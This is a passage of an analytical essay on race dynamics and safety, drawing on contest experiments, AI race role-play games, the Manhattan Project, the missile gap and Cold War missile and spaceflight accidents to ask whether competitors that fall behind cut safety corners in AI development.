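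The players could also see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk after every round. Rival laboratories hide much of this, so they would have to respond to rumours and guesses. If people do copy their rivals, visibility could help as well as harm, because players were also more likely to move safely after a rival had done so. This gives some support to the idea that one side's visible restraint can encourage the other's. But a country that moved safely in every round, whatever its rival did, would probably lose this game.

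### Earlier contests

Studies of sport avoid the problem of small stakes. In international weightlifting, athletes must announce the weight they will attempt, so researchers can measure intended risk separately from success. *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments* found that lower-ranked athletes took more risk, down to about sixth place, but that risk-taking then fell towards the bottom of the rankings. A later version by Genakos and Pagliero, *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, concludes that learning the rankings leads people just behind the leaders to take greater risks. This resembles the prediction by Stafford and his co-authors that competitors who are slightly behind gamble while those far behind give up.

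*Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* tested the theory that those who are behind gamble at the end because they have nothing to lose. It examined professional teams with clear incentives to win, and the results did not support the theory. The pattern among weightlifters may therefore depend on the sport. A failed lift is also much less serious than the accidents people fear from AI.

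The number of competitors also seems to affect how much risk people take. Spadoni and Potters (2018), in *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, compared two-player and eight-player contests. In some, a better performance only improved a player's chance of winning, while in others the best performance always won. Players were especially prone to take risks in eight-player contests where the best performance always won. Two-player experiments may therefore understate the pressure on AI companies, which have several serious rivals. The finding also suggests that telling people a tiny lead will decide the race could make them more reckless.

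Some people take risks even without such pressure. *Gambling in risk-taking contests* (2024) found laboratory behaviour consistent with people enjoying risk for its own sake, and suggested that contest rewards might even reduce this inclination. This is another reason not to assume that rivalry caused all the unsafe moves in the AI race experiment.

### Patent races and the cost of trying

Experiments on patent races measure how much competitors invest, which is closer to speeding up than to cutting safety. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a well-known economic theory in which the leader should invest more than the follower. Leaders in the experiment did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and a widening gap did not turn the race into a monopoly. Tied players invested more as they neared the finish, but this gave the theory only limited support because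 players in general invested more as they made progress.

In an experiment reported in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), two players chose in each period to do no research, a little or a lot. If both invested, each also gained some knowledge from the other. On average, players invested most when they were level, less when they led and least when they were behind. Players who began behind won less often, and races that began level wasted more money than those in which one player had a head start. Kassab and Xie also describe a 2018 experiment by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which stronger competition raised research spending by firms that were level and lowered it among firms that were behind.

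These results seem inconsistent with the idea that falling behind makes people race harder, but losers faced different costs in the two kinds of experiment. In a patent race, a follower who spends more on research and still loses has wasted the money. In the AI race experiment, losers were no worse off for having made unsafe moves. Falling behind might therefore discourage a laboratory from buying more chips but still tempt it to skip a test, which saves money immediately. This is a guess, because no experiment described here gave players both options. The patent races suggest that competition is fiercest between close rivals and that a large lead may weaken it.

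### Playing at governments and companies

Role-playing games can include spies, alliances and elections, which these experiments lack. The largest published set of observations from role-playing games about an AI race comes from "Intelligence Rising", which researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing in the late 2010s. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, lasting almost 200 hours in total.

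Four teams represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses up to two policies and what its AI researchers should work on. It can keep these choices secret. A facilitator decides the results, and dice usually determine whether the game's most advanced AI is safe.

Most games had between 8 and 12 players. The players came from AI companies, think tanks, universities, training courses and insurers, among others. In 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so. Most games with a known location took place in Britain or the United States, and players were often young, well educated and already interested in AI risk.

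Several things happened again and again:

- Companies raced whenever research was public. They told governments that safety mattered, but often neglected it themselves until the end.
- Teams stole each other's research, and several often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time.
- In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the AI jointly, and when one did, at least one team usually cheated.

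In almost all the games, facilitators explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay over safety concerns. No team took it, although many players knew the dangers well.

This is weak evidence about what real leaders would do. The paper relies on the memories of three facilitators who also designed the game and co-wrote the paper. They filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games, and they shared their experiences with each other along the way, so their accounts are not independent. Most of its findings are given as "often" or "usually", without counts. Players who refuse to delay also lose nothing if the imaginary world ends, and on the last turn they may just want to see what happens.

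The rules also pushed players towards some of these results. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted, and made technology progress faster than they expected it to in reality. After teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, which may have encouraged cheating. The facilitators noticed that players struggled to think of effective regulation, but these players had to invent policies themselves. The paper leaves out games played with a newer version that includes a set of policies for governing AI. Westerners played most of the Chinese leaders, so the observation that "China" took safety at least as seriously as the United States is weak evidence of how Beijing would behave.

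The games are more useful for finding possibilities that a simpler model leaves out. In the models by Armstrong and Roussel and their co-authors, for example, a competitor that is behind can go faster but cannot attack the leader or steal its work. The facilitators came to worry more about war after watching players who were falling behind do both. They also saw games end better when players paused development well before reaching the most advanced AI, which left time to check its safety, although they thought such a pause might be less realistic. Pausing at that stage is easier for the leader than stopping on the last turn, when it is close to winning and a rival is close behind.

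## The German atomic bomb and the missile gap

Governments usually have to guess how far a rival has got, unlike the players in the AI race experiment. Twice in the twentieth century, the United States raced against a rival whose progress it had greatly overestimated. It first feared a German atomic bomb, and later a Soviet lead in long-range missiles.

### The race against a German bomb

German scientists were the first to split the uranium atom. In August 1939 the physicists Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, who had fled the Nazis, warned President Franklin Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible and urged him to support research on it. They had good reason to worry, because Germany began its uranium research two years before the United States, according to HistoryNet. Germany also quickly repaired a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which is used in one kind of nuclear reactor,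 after the Allies damaged it.

American fears peaked in mid-1942. On 22 June Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bomb was due. Compton had no intelligence reports on the German work, so he assumed that German physicists were as able and well informed as his own. His warning also helped his case for speeding up the American project.

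That same month, German leaders decided against building a bomb on an industrial scale. Armaments minister Albert Speer and his physicists thought it would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. German scientists went on studying reactors, but, as the Nuclear Museum explains, they never turned their research into a large industrial programme. The United States did so through the Manhattan Project, which consumed 0.4 per cent of the country's economic output at its height in 1944.

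By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. The British had a spy in Germany, the chemist Paul Rosbaud, and could follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist. They also saw no sign of the huge factories that a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that this evidence was indirect and that he could not treat it as final. His caution was understandable, but no failed search for a German factory could have satisfied him, because there might always be one somewhere else.

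In November 1944 an Allied team entered Strasbourg and seized the papers of German physicists there. Samuel Goudsmit, the team's scientific leader, later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons, as quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. He was less certain at the time, and Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the Allies captured the German scientists and their materials the following spring.

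Joseph Rotblat, a physicist working on the American bomb at Los Alamos, left the project at the end of 1944 because there was no longer a German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist to do so. The others continued, and in August 1945, three months after Germany's surrender, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme. The war against Japan gave the project a new purpose, so the fact that it continued doesn't prove that momentum alone kept it going. But the project did continue after the fear of a rival that started it had gone.

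### Could a test ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley, California, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Air is mostly nitrogen. If the explosion made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to make more nuclei fuse, and the reaction could spread around the world.

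Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, traveled to Michigan to discuss the problem with Compton. According to a 1959 account by the novelist Pearl Buck, retold in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would accept no more than about a three-in-a-million chance of such a disaster. But whether the risk was below that limit depended on a theoretical argument, and the chance that physicists had made an important mistake in a new field was surely higher than three in a million.

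Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told an interviewer that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", according to Nautilus. He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. A nuclear fire can spread only if burning air gains energy from fusion faster than it radiates it away. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out this argument in a 1946 report. They deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen would react, and losses still exceeded gains at every temperature they considered.

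A bomb would also have had to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to the most dangerous temperature, which by their figures would have required the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of material. The bomb tested in 1945 contained about six kilograms of plutonium. They still concluded that further work was "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. By then the United States had exploded several atomic bombs.

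The physicists had made similar calculations before the first test, in July 1945, and by then most of them treated the danger as a joke. Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. But James Conant, one of the project's senior scientists, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire when the flash lasted longer than he had expected.

Stafford and colleagues open their paper with this episode and point out that the United States built its bomb partly out of fear of a German one. Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so that fear cannot explain the decision to go ahead with it. The physicists had studied the danger for three years, so it isn't clear that they skipped a check to save time.

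Their safety margin was weaker in that so few people could question the decision. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no evidence that the scientists had ever told the civilian government that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In Germany, by contrast, Hitler heard about this danger, which Heisenberg could not rule out. Fear of Germany had justified the secrecy around the American project, and that secrecy let a small group accept the risk for everyone else.

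### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later the Gaither Report, written by a panel of experts for President Dwight Eisenhower, warned that the United States was falling behind in missiles. Many officials feared that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground in a surprise attack, preventing retaliation.

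Ellsberg was then an analyst at RAND. In his 2017 memoir *The Doomsday Machine*, he recalls secret 1958 predictions that the Soviet Union would almost certainly have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. He and a young colleague declined to join RAND's generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to benefit.

American agencies disagreed widely about the numbers. The 1960 forecasts in the table come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The later figures come from *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a secret joint estimate of 21 September that the State Department's Office of the Historian has since published.

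| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs ready to launch | In 1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

In June 1961 the official estimate of the Soviet ICBM force was still 50 to 100. Ellsberg later wrote that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. The September estimate was less precise. Its lower end allowed for a few launchers at a test range and perhaps one other site. Its upper end allowed for sites missed by analysts, who thought they had good coverage of just over half of the areas where the missiles were most likely to be. Either way, the United States was ahead, and the CIA's 1960 forecast had been at least six times too high.

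The earlier estimates were based on the assumption that the Soviet Union was steadily deploying its first ICBM. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged this belief by boasting that his country was turning out missiles "like sausages". Evidence about test ranges and missile sites now led American analysts to conclude that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of the cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model. Gresham also credits intelligence from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer whom his government later executed for spying.

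The Air Force, which stood to gain most from an American missile build-up, had the highest estimates in both years. The Army and Navy had the lowest in 1960. This doesn't prove dishonesty, but a government choosing between estimates should consider who would benefit from each.

The Soviet threat was real. The September estimate confirmed that the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 medium-range missile launchers, most within range of targets in Europe. Analysts also expected it to build hundreds of ICBMs over the following years. But they had overestimated how soon it could launch a disarming attack on the United States.

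### More missiles, less time

The missile gap helped people who wanted a larger American arsenal. The head of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the country's bombers and ICBMs, pressed for 10,000 Minuteman missiles, about ten times as many as the United States eventually built. The American build-up did not slow down after the September estimate. It is hard to say how many missiles the United States would have built without the mistaken forecasts, because military budgets also depend on domestic politics and rivalry between the armed services. War on the Rocks describes Cold War studies that examined whether each superpower had really been reacting to the other's weapons.

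A larger arsenal is not necessarily less safe. A thousand missiles that only the president can launch may be less likely to start an accidental war than fifty under loose control. ICBMs reduced safety mainly by leaving less time for decisions. Bombers take hours to reach their targets, and their crews can turn back. An ICBM arrives in about half an hour and cannot be recalled, so a president warned of an attack has only minutes to find out whether the warning is false. The missile gap probably brought this about a few years sooner, but the Soviet Union was also developing ICBMs, so it would almost certainly have happened anyway.

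Eisenhower reduced safety more directly when he let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons on their own authority if the Soviet Union invaded. As Stafford and colleagues recount, he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a nuclear war, but he accepted the risk because an invasion might cut communications with Washington. He traded safety for military readiness, but he was worried about a land war in Europe, so the mistaken missile estimates can't explain his decision. Accidents in Cold War programmes are better evidence of whether haste made weapons more dangerous.

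A later Soviet mistake has a clearer link to safety. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. The United States did disarm, but the Soviet Union assumed that it would cheat. Partly for this reason, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, and dangerous microbes escaped from its laboratories several times.

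### Checking that the race exists

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, who study catastrophic risks, apply the two American cases to AI in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They want governments to gather good intelligence on a rival's abilities and intentions before starting a crash programme, though they do not oppose every such programme. They cite the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warns that AI progress is fairly easy to fake. A country that believed a rival's staged demonstration could spend a fortune trying to match something that doesn't work.

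Outsiders can look for signs of a secret AI project, such as leading researchers who stop publishing, new data centres with no obvious customers or unexplained government spending. They should distinguish a country's abilities from its intentions, because it can have excellent AI without racing to build superintelligence. Whether China is racing to build it is disputed.

Ellsberg also warns about secret information. He and his colleagues had access to classified estimates and thought they understood the danger better than Congress, the public or even the president. The corrected estimate led him to doubt both the forecast and his belief that the Soviet Union was pursuing world conquest as Hitler had, because the Soviets could have built many more missiles in the years after their first test but had chosen not to. The government classified the corrected estimate above "top secret", so many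 people who had believed in the gap never saw the evidence against it.

Belfield and Ruhl concede that American scientists were "surely right" to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about the German programme. Even a one-in-ten chance that Hitler would be the only leader with atomic bombs would have justified a large effort to prevent it. Belfield and Ruhl's criticism is stronger for 1944, when there was much better evidence and almost nobody reconsidered.

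A rival can also be faster than expected. American intelligence had thought the Soviet Union would need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949, only four years after Hiroshima. But Belfield and Ruhl point out that Soviet spies had stolen American designs, so the American crash programme itself helped the Soviet Union catch up. If states can steal AI models as easily, a leader that speeds up will also speed up its rivals.

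American analysts also made the opposite mistake with missiles. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* explains that in the 1960s they underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force. A government that checks only once whether its rival is racing can therefore reach a correct conclusion that becomes badly wrong within a few years.

Belfield and Ruhl chose the two American cases as warnings, so we can't use them to estimate how often states overestimate their rivals. But the cases show that talented people with access to secret information can make this mistake, and that the weapons programs it prompts may continue after it is corrected.

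### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, draws a different conclusion from the early Cold War. She argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other from 1945 to 1962, and that this led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects a similar danger in the years before AGI, which she thinks is 15 to 30 years away, so she sees advantages in getting there faster. AGI might then help governments predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

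She proposes only moderate openness. States and companies could keep their designs secret, but rivals would need to see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. She suggests tracking computing power and energy use, and accepts that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival stays secretive.

The missile gap supports the first part of her argument. Uncertainty made American planners fear an attack that the Soviet Union could not have carried out, until better information corrected them. But her comparison with nuclear weapons is too optimistic, because American agencies badly misjudged even the missiles, which she writes are easier to count than AI capabilities.

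The case gives less support to her claim that speed would help. The United States found out the truth by improving its intelligence, which it could have done without building any extra missiles. Faster Soviet deployment would also have ended the uncertainty, but only by making the threat real.

Revealing the truth did not immediately make the superpowers safer, either. On 21 October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was ahead. Nine days later the Soviet Union set off the most powerful nuclear explosion in history. The following year it put medium-range missiles in Cuba, within range of American cities, and President John F. Kennedy later estimated that the chance of war in the resulting crisis had been between one in three and even. Gilpatric's speech may have contributed to the crisis by humiliating Khrushchev and showing that his bluff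 had failed. Kreps could reply that each side was still unsure what the other intended and how far it would go. But when the Soviet Union was behind, it had gained from American uncertainty, and a state that is behind in AI may likewise refuse to reveal its progress.

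## Accidents in the Cold War missile, submarine and space programmes

The Soviet Union was behind the United States in missiles, even as American officials worried about a missile gap. It also trailed in missile submarines and, by 1967, in crewed spaceflight. If fear of lagging makes people careless, these programmes are a good place to look for evidence. An accident alone proves little, because complicated machines fail even when nobody is in a hurry. Evidence is also needed that someone skipped a known precaution to save time, and that they were hurrying because of a rival. Four accidents from the 1960s meet this standard to very different degrees.

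### The R-16 explosion

The first Soviet intercontinental missile, the R-7, was a poor weapon. According to NASA's *Challenge to Apollo*, a history of the Soviet space programme by Asif Siddiqi, Soviet leaders hoped its successor, the R-16, would supply the strength Khrushchev had been boasting about. The R-16's first launch was due in July 1961. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*, which draws on the memoirs of the rocket designer Boris Chertok, reports that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces, brought it forward by eight months because he wanted to launch before 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Russian Revolution.

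According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, crews at the launch site filled the rocket on 23 October with corrosive propellants that ignite on contact. They then found a leak of more than 140 drops a minute, which the managers called acceptable. Later that day a faulty control panel burst the wrong set of seals, so the rocket could stay fuelled for no more than two days. Draining it would have made it unusable, and the team had no procedure for this. The head of the launch site later said that his staff had proposed draining it anyway, but that their superiors refused. Nedelin reportedly shouted that there would be no chance for such things in a nuclear war.

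Technicians repaired the rocket while it was fuelled and ran several tests at the same time. On the second day, according to eyewitnesses, the Kremlin called Nedelin at least twice to ask when the rocket would fly. He then sat down less than 20 metres from it. Someone had left a switch that controlled the launch sequence in the wrong position. When a technician reset it with the batteries already connected, the second-stage engine started and its flame burned through the fuel tank below. About 250 people were near the rocket, and many of them should have left before fuelling began.

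Official lists record 92 deaths, including Nedelin's. *Challenge to Apollo* gives 126 and notes other counts as high as 165. The government said that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and kept to this story until 1989.

The commission of inquiry, which reported to the Kremlin and was unlikely to criticise it, blamed overconfident managers and a control system that allowed the engine to start at the wrong time. It recommended resuming tests in November. The wiring fault might have caused an explosion in an unhurried programme too, but far fewer people would have died if Nedelin had enforced the safety rules. Haste clearly made the accident worse, although the deadline was a Soviet holiday, unrelated to any American launch.

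### The reactor failure on K-19

K-19, the first Soviet nuclear-powered submarine to carry ballistic missiles, had three of them. The first American submarine of this kind had begun its patrols in November 1960 with 16.

Before it entered service, the Soviet submarine K-19 had a bent reactor-control rod, flooding during sea trials and a rubber hull coating that came off, according to War History Online's *The Soviet ‘Hiroshima’ Submarine That Inspired Harrison Ford’s ‘K-19*. Its captain, Nikolai Zateyev, called the boat unfit for service and said the builders had cut corners because of the rush to catch up with the Americans, according to We Are The Mighty's *This cursed Soviet submarine nearly caused a nuclear disaster*. The navy commissioned it anyway in April 1961.

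On 4 July 1961, one of the submarine's two reactors lost its cooling in the North Atlantic. A declassified account released by the U.S. Department of Defense describes a burst pipe that nobody could reach to repair, but mentions other reports of a broken pump. 19FortyFive attributes the leak to a faulty weld that had left an invisible crack. The reactor had no backup cooling system, so the crew had to build one while exposed to intense radiation. The system worked, but eight of the men who did the repairs died of radiation sickness, according to *This Day in History*.

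The National Interest's *Russia's K-19* says the boat lacked backup cooling because the Soviet Union had launched it so quickly. This is plausible, since a hurried project might leave out a backup system. But much of the evidence that the boat was rushed comes from Zateyev, who had reason to blame the builders, and from popular histories. The designers may also have underestimated the danger or wanted to save space.

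### The Apollo 1 fire

President Kennedy promised in 1961 that the United States would land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. The Soviet Union was then ahead in space, but by January 1967 the United States had overtaken it.

On 27 January the astronauts Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch in a sealed Apollo spacecraft on the pad. Pure oxygen filled the cabin at slightly above normal air pressure, and many ordinary materials burn fiercely in those conditions. A fire broke out and raised the pressure inside, which held the inward-opening hatch shut. All three men died before rescuers could open it.

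NASA's review board never identified the spark that started the fire. According to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, the board thought "some minor malfunction" had probably caused it. BTW Media lists six conditions the board held responsible: the pressurised oxygen, a large amount of flammable material, vulnerable wiring, vulnerable pipes carrying flammable coolant, inadequate means of escape and inadequate preparations for rescue.

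The work showed signs of hurry. In late 1965 the director of the Apollo programme had complained to the manufacturer about delays and poor workmanship, and the spacecraft was delivered with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished. But NASA had used pure oxygen, the worst hazard, since its first crewed flights. Because the rocket contained no fuel, NASA had not classed the rehearsal as dangerous.

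A Senate committee found that NASA was completely unprepared for such a fire, although the hazards of pure oxygen were well documented. It blamed a long run of successes for "overconfidence and complacency". Competition may have contributed to the bad workmanship, but it doesn't explain why NASA stopped worrying about oxygen, since an agency with no rival could have made the same mistake.

### Soyuz 1

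Six weeks after the fire, Nikolai Kamanin, the head of Soviet cosmonaut training, told Warsaw Radio that American haste had killed the astronauts and that the Soviet Union was not in a hurry. At the time, the Soviet programme was deciding whether to put people in the Soyuz, a new spacecraft that had failed all three of its uncrewed tests. The first was destroyed after failing to orient itself for re-entry, the second was lost in an explosion that wrecked its launch pad, and the third sank in a lake with a hole in its heat shield.

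The Space Review's *Fifty years later* explains why the programme didn't wait for a successful test. The Soviet Union had flown no cosmonauts since March 1965, while the United States had completed ten crewed Gemini missions. May Day was close, and the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution fell later in the year. Most designers recommended a crewed flight, and at least three officials who objected were overruled in meetings. The plan was to launch two spacecraft a day apart, dock them in orbit and have two cosmonauts cross from one to the other.

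Vladimir Komarov took off alone in Soyuz 1 on 23 April 1967. One of the spacecraft's two solar panels failed to open, and other systems failed too. Managers cancelled a planned second launch and ordered him home. He steered the spacecraft into the right position by hand, but the main parachute jammed in its container and the backup tangled with a smaller parachute. The spacecraft hit the ground at about 144 kilometres an hour, killing him.

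The official inquiry concluded that air pressure inside the capsule had squeezed the parachute container. Chertok later described another theory, that workers had baked the capsule's protective coating without properly covering the containers, which left their inner walls rough and sticky. RussianSpaceWeb's *Investigation into the Soyuz-1 accident* notes that Konstantin Feoktistov, another leading designer, found no support for this in the production records. Under either theory, the second spacecraft probably had the same flaw and could have killed its three cosmonauts.

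If the official explanation is right, the three failed tests gave engineers no chance to notice the problem, because one spacecraft never reached the landing stage, one never left the ground, and the hole in the third let the pressure equalise. Another uncrewed flight might therefore have saved Komarov's life. But it might also have missed the flaw, as four drops from aircraft had, and none of the officials who objected to the launch had foreseen a parachute failure.

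Vasily Mishin, who headed the design bureau, complained in 1990 that he had never been free of pressure from above, but denied that it had caused mistakes. He said that no supervisor would have approved the flight without being certain of his own system. But the bureau had skipped a test that its own rules required, and *Challenge to Apollo* concludes that the flight went ahead because the Soviet Union had fallen so far behind the United States. Of the four accidents, this one has the clearest link between falling behind and shorter testing.

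Popular accounts are more dramatic. *Starman*, a biography of the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony, claims that inspectors found 203 faults before the launch, that Gagarin wrote a memo to stop it, and that Komarov expected to die. *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors* (Wolchover, 2011) reports that the book's new claims depended on a single former KGB officer whose story nobody had verified. In a reply reprinted in Gizmodo's *What really happened to cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov*, Siddiqi says that Komarov never told ground control he was about to die. A better-documented count comes from The Space Review, which says that engineers reported 101 anomalies across the two spacecraft on 14 April. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many anomalies a normal launch had. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Mishin's notes suggest that Komarov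 himself had pressed for crewed flights to begin soon.

### Did the side that was behind take more risk?

| Accident | Country's position | Deaths | What was missing | Evidence that haste mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-16, 1960 | Behind in long-range missiles | 92 on official lists | Readiness to stop | Strong |
| K-19, 1961 | Behind in missile submarines | 8 | Backup cooling | Moderate |
| Apollo 1, 1967 | Ahead in crewed spaceflight | 3 | Fire precautions and a quick way out | Weak |
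| Soyuz 1, 1967 | Behind in crewed spaceflight | 1 | A successful uncrewed test | Strong |

Three of the four accidents happened to the side that was behind, including the two with the best evidence of haste. But all three were Soviet. The Soviet system kept accidents secret and made it hard to challenge a superior, so the same disasters might have happened even if the Soviet Union had been well ahead.

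Comparing Soyuz with an earlier project at the same design bureau removes some of this difficulty. In October 1960 Soviet leaders approved a plan to put the first person in space that December, ahead of the American Mercury programme. The R-16 disaster delayed the work, and then two uncrewed flights failed in December. In response, the managers required two more uncrewed flights of the version of the spacecraft that would carry a person. Both succeeded, and Gagarin flew on 12 April 1961, only 23 days before the first American astronaut.

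The bureau kept its tests in 1961 despite a very close race, but dropped them in 1967, when it was well behind. That supports the idea that lagging makes people less careful. It isn't conclusive, because Sergei Korolev, who led the bureau in 1961, died in 1966, and his successor, Mishin, was a weaker manager. Korolev also took great risks while he was ahead. In 1965 he launched the crew of Voskhod 2, the first spacewalk mission, without a fully successful test flight beforehand.

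### How NASA could afford to stop

After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA flew no astronauts until October 1968, more than 20 months later, though it made three uncrewed Apollo flights in that time. Engineers replaced much of the flammable material, filled the cabin with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen on the launch pad, and designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds. NASA (1968) describes a detailed review of the whole programme, including its management.

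The halt shows that a competitor can stop for safety during a race and still win. Several things made stopping easier for NASA. It was ahead, and it still had almost three years to meet Kennedy's deadline. The deaths were public, and Congress was investigating. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* describes speculation in the press that the government might ground Apollo, so flying again without a convincing repair could have ended the programme. NASA also kept building rockets and spacecraft while its astronauts stayed on the ground. A pause in use sets a competitor back less than a pause in development, and this difference also matters for the halts at AI companies in 2026.

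The Soviet Union soon stopped too, when the crash of Soyuz 1 halted all three of its crewed space projects. No cosmonaut flew again until October 1968. NASA had stopped first, without any promise that the Soviet Union would do the same, but for most of the halt it had no Soviet crewed flights to worry about. It is impossible to know whether NASA would have waited as long if Soyuz 1 had landed safely.

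NASA also took a considerable risk in December 1968, when it sent Apollo 8 around the Moon on a type of rocket that had never carried people and had suffered engine failures on its previous flight. The lunar lander was late, and American intelligence had warned that the Soviet Union might send cosmonauts around the Moon first. Kamanin publicly called the flight an "unjustified risk". But in his diary, quoted by Gerovitch, he admitted that his country was two or three years behind, and partly blamed its attempts to automate everything in the Soyuz.

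### Rickover's reactors

The US Navy's reactor programme is stronger evidence that speed and safety can go together. Admiral Hyman Rickover led it from the late 1940s until 1982. Its first submarine, the Nautilus, sailed under nuclear power in January 1955, less than three years after construction began. Between 1959 and 1967 the Navy commissioned 41 nuclear submarines armed with ballistic missiles. The Navy says none of its ships has ever had a reactor accident.

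Rickover saved time by testing and building in parallel. While the shipyard worked on the Nautilus, his engineers ran a full-size version of its reactor in the Idaho desert. In 1953 they ran it at full power for long enough to have taken a submarine across the Atlantic. The prototype was expensive, but it let them find faults without delaying the ship, and crews could train on it.

He also had unusual authority because he held posts in both the Navy and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so an admiral who wanted to move faster couldn't easily overrule him on reactor safety. He personally interviewed the officers who would run the reactors and was willing to reject them. He stayed for over 30 years, so he had to deal with the results of his decisions. Nedelin, by contrast, was both the senior military customer for the R-16 and the chairman of the commission overseeing its tests, and nobody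 at the launch site could make him leave the pad.

Rickover's record has limits. In 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank with 129 men. Navy investigators thought a leaking pipe had probably caused flooding and that the reactor had then shut down, leaving the boat without enough power to surface. Radiation from the reactor harmed no one, but the submarine as a whole was unsafe, and the Navy later tightened its rules for hulls and pipes. The United States was also ahead of the Soviet Union, whose first nuclear submarine sailed more than three years after the Nautilus. Rickover's record therefore shows that a rich country in the lead can move fast without neglecting reactor safety, but not that a country that was behind would do the same.

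### The problem of choosing cases by outcome

The four cases in this section were chosen because they ended in accidents, which makes it easy to overestimate the effect of haste. Suppose 80 out of 100 projects are hurried, and 5 per cent of projects have a fatal accident, hurried or not. Four hurried projects and one unhurried project will then have accidents. Someone who studied only the accidents would find haste in four out of five, although it had made no difference. Measuring the effect of haste would require knowing how many hurried projects ended safely, and nobody has compiled that figure for the Cold War.

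Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. A week before the launch of Soyuz 1, Kamanin wrote in his diary that he lacked confidence in the flight but saw no strong enough reason to object. People probably had similar doubts before many successful launches, which historians have had less reason to study.

Accidents also happen without a race. Three cosmonauts died on Soyuz 11 in 1971, after the contest to reach the Moon was over. The American space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven, while the United States and Russia were building a space station together. Investigators found that NASA's managers were under pressure to meet a construction deadline for the station. Governments can create schedule pressure without a rival, so ending a race would not remove all of it.

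Comparisons with AI have a further limit. Scott points out in *Beyond the Space Race* that the space race had clear milestones, such as reaching orbit or landing on the Moon, while AI development has no obvious end point. NASA could work out how long it could pause and still reach the Moon before 1970, but an AI company has no such date to plan around.

A failed rocket also mainly harms the country that launches it, whereas an AI failure might harm everyone. Soviet accidents did most of their damage to the Soviet Union, and its leaders still took the risks. A state that expected others to share the damage would have even less reason to be careful, as in Gan's model of competing companies. Soviet engineers could also redesign the parachute container after Soyuz 1 and try again, but people who had lost control of an AI system might not get a second attempt.

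## Chip export controls, DeepSeek and the length of the American lead

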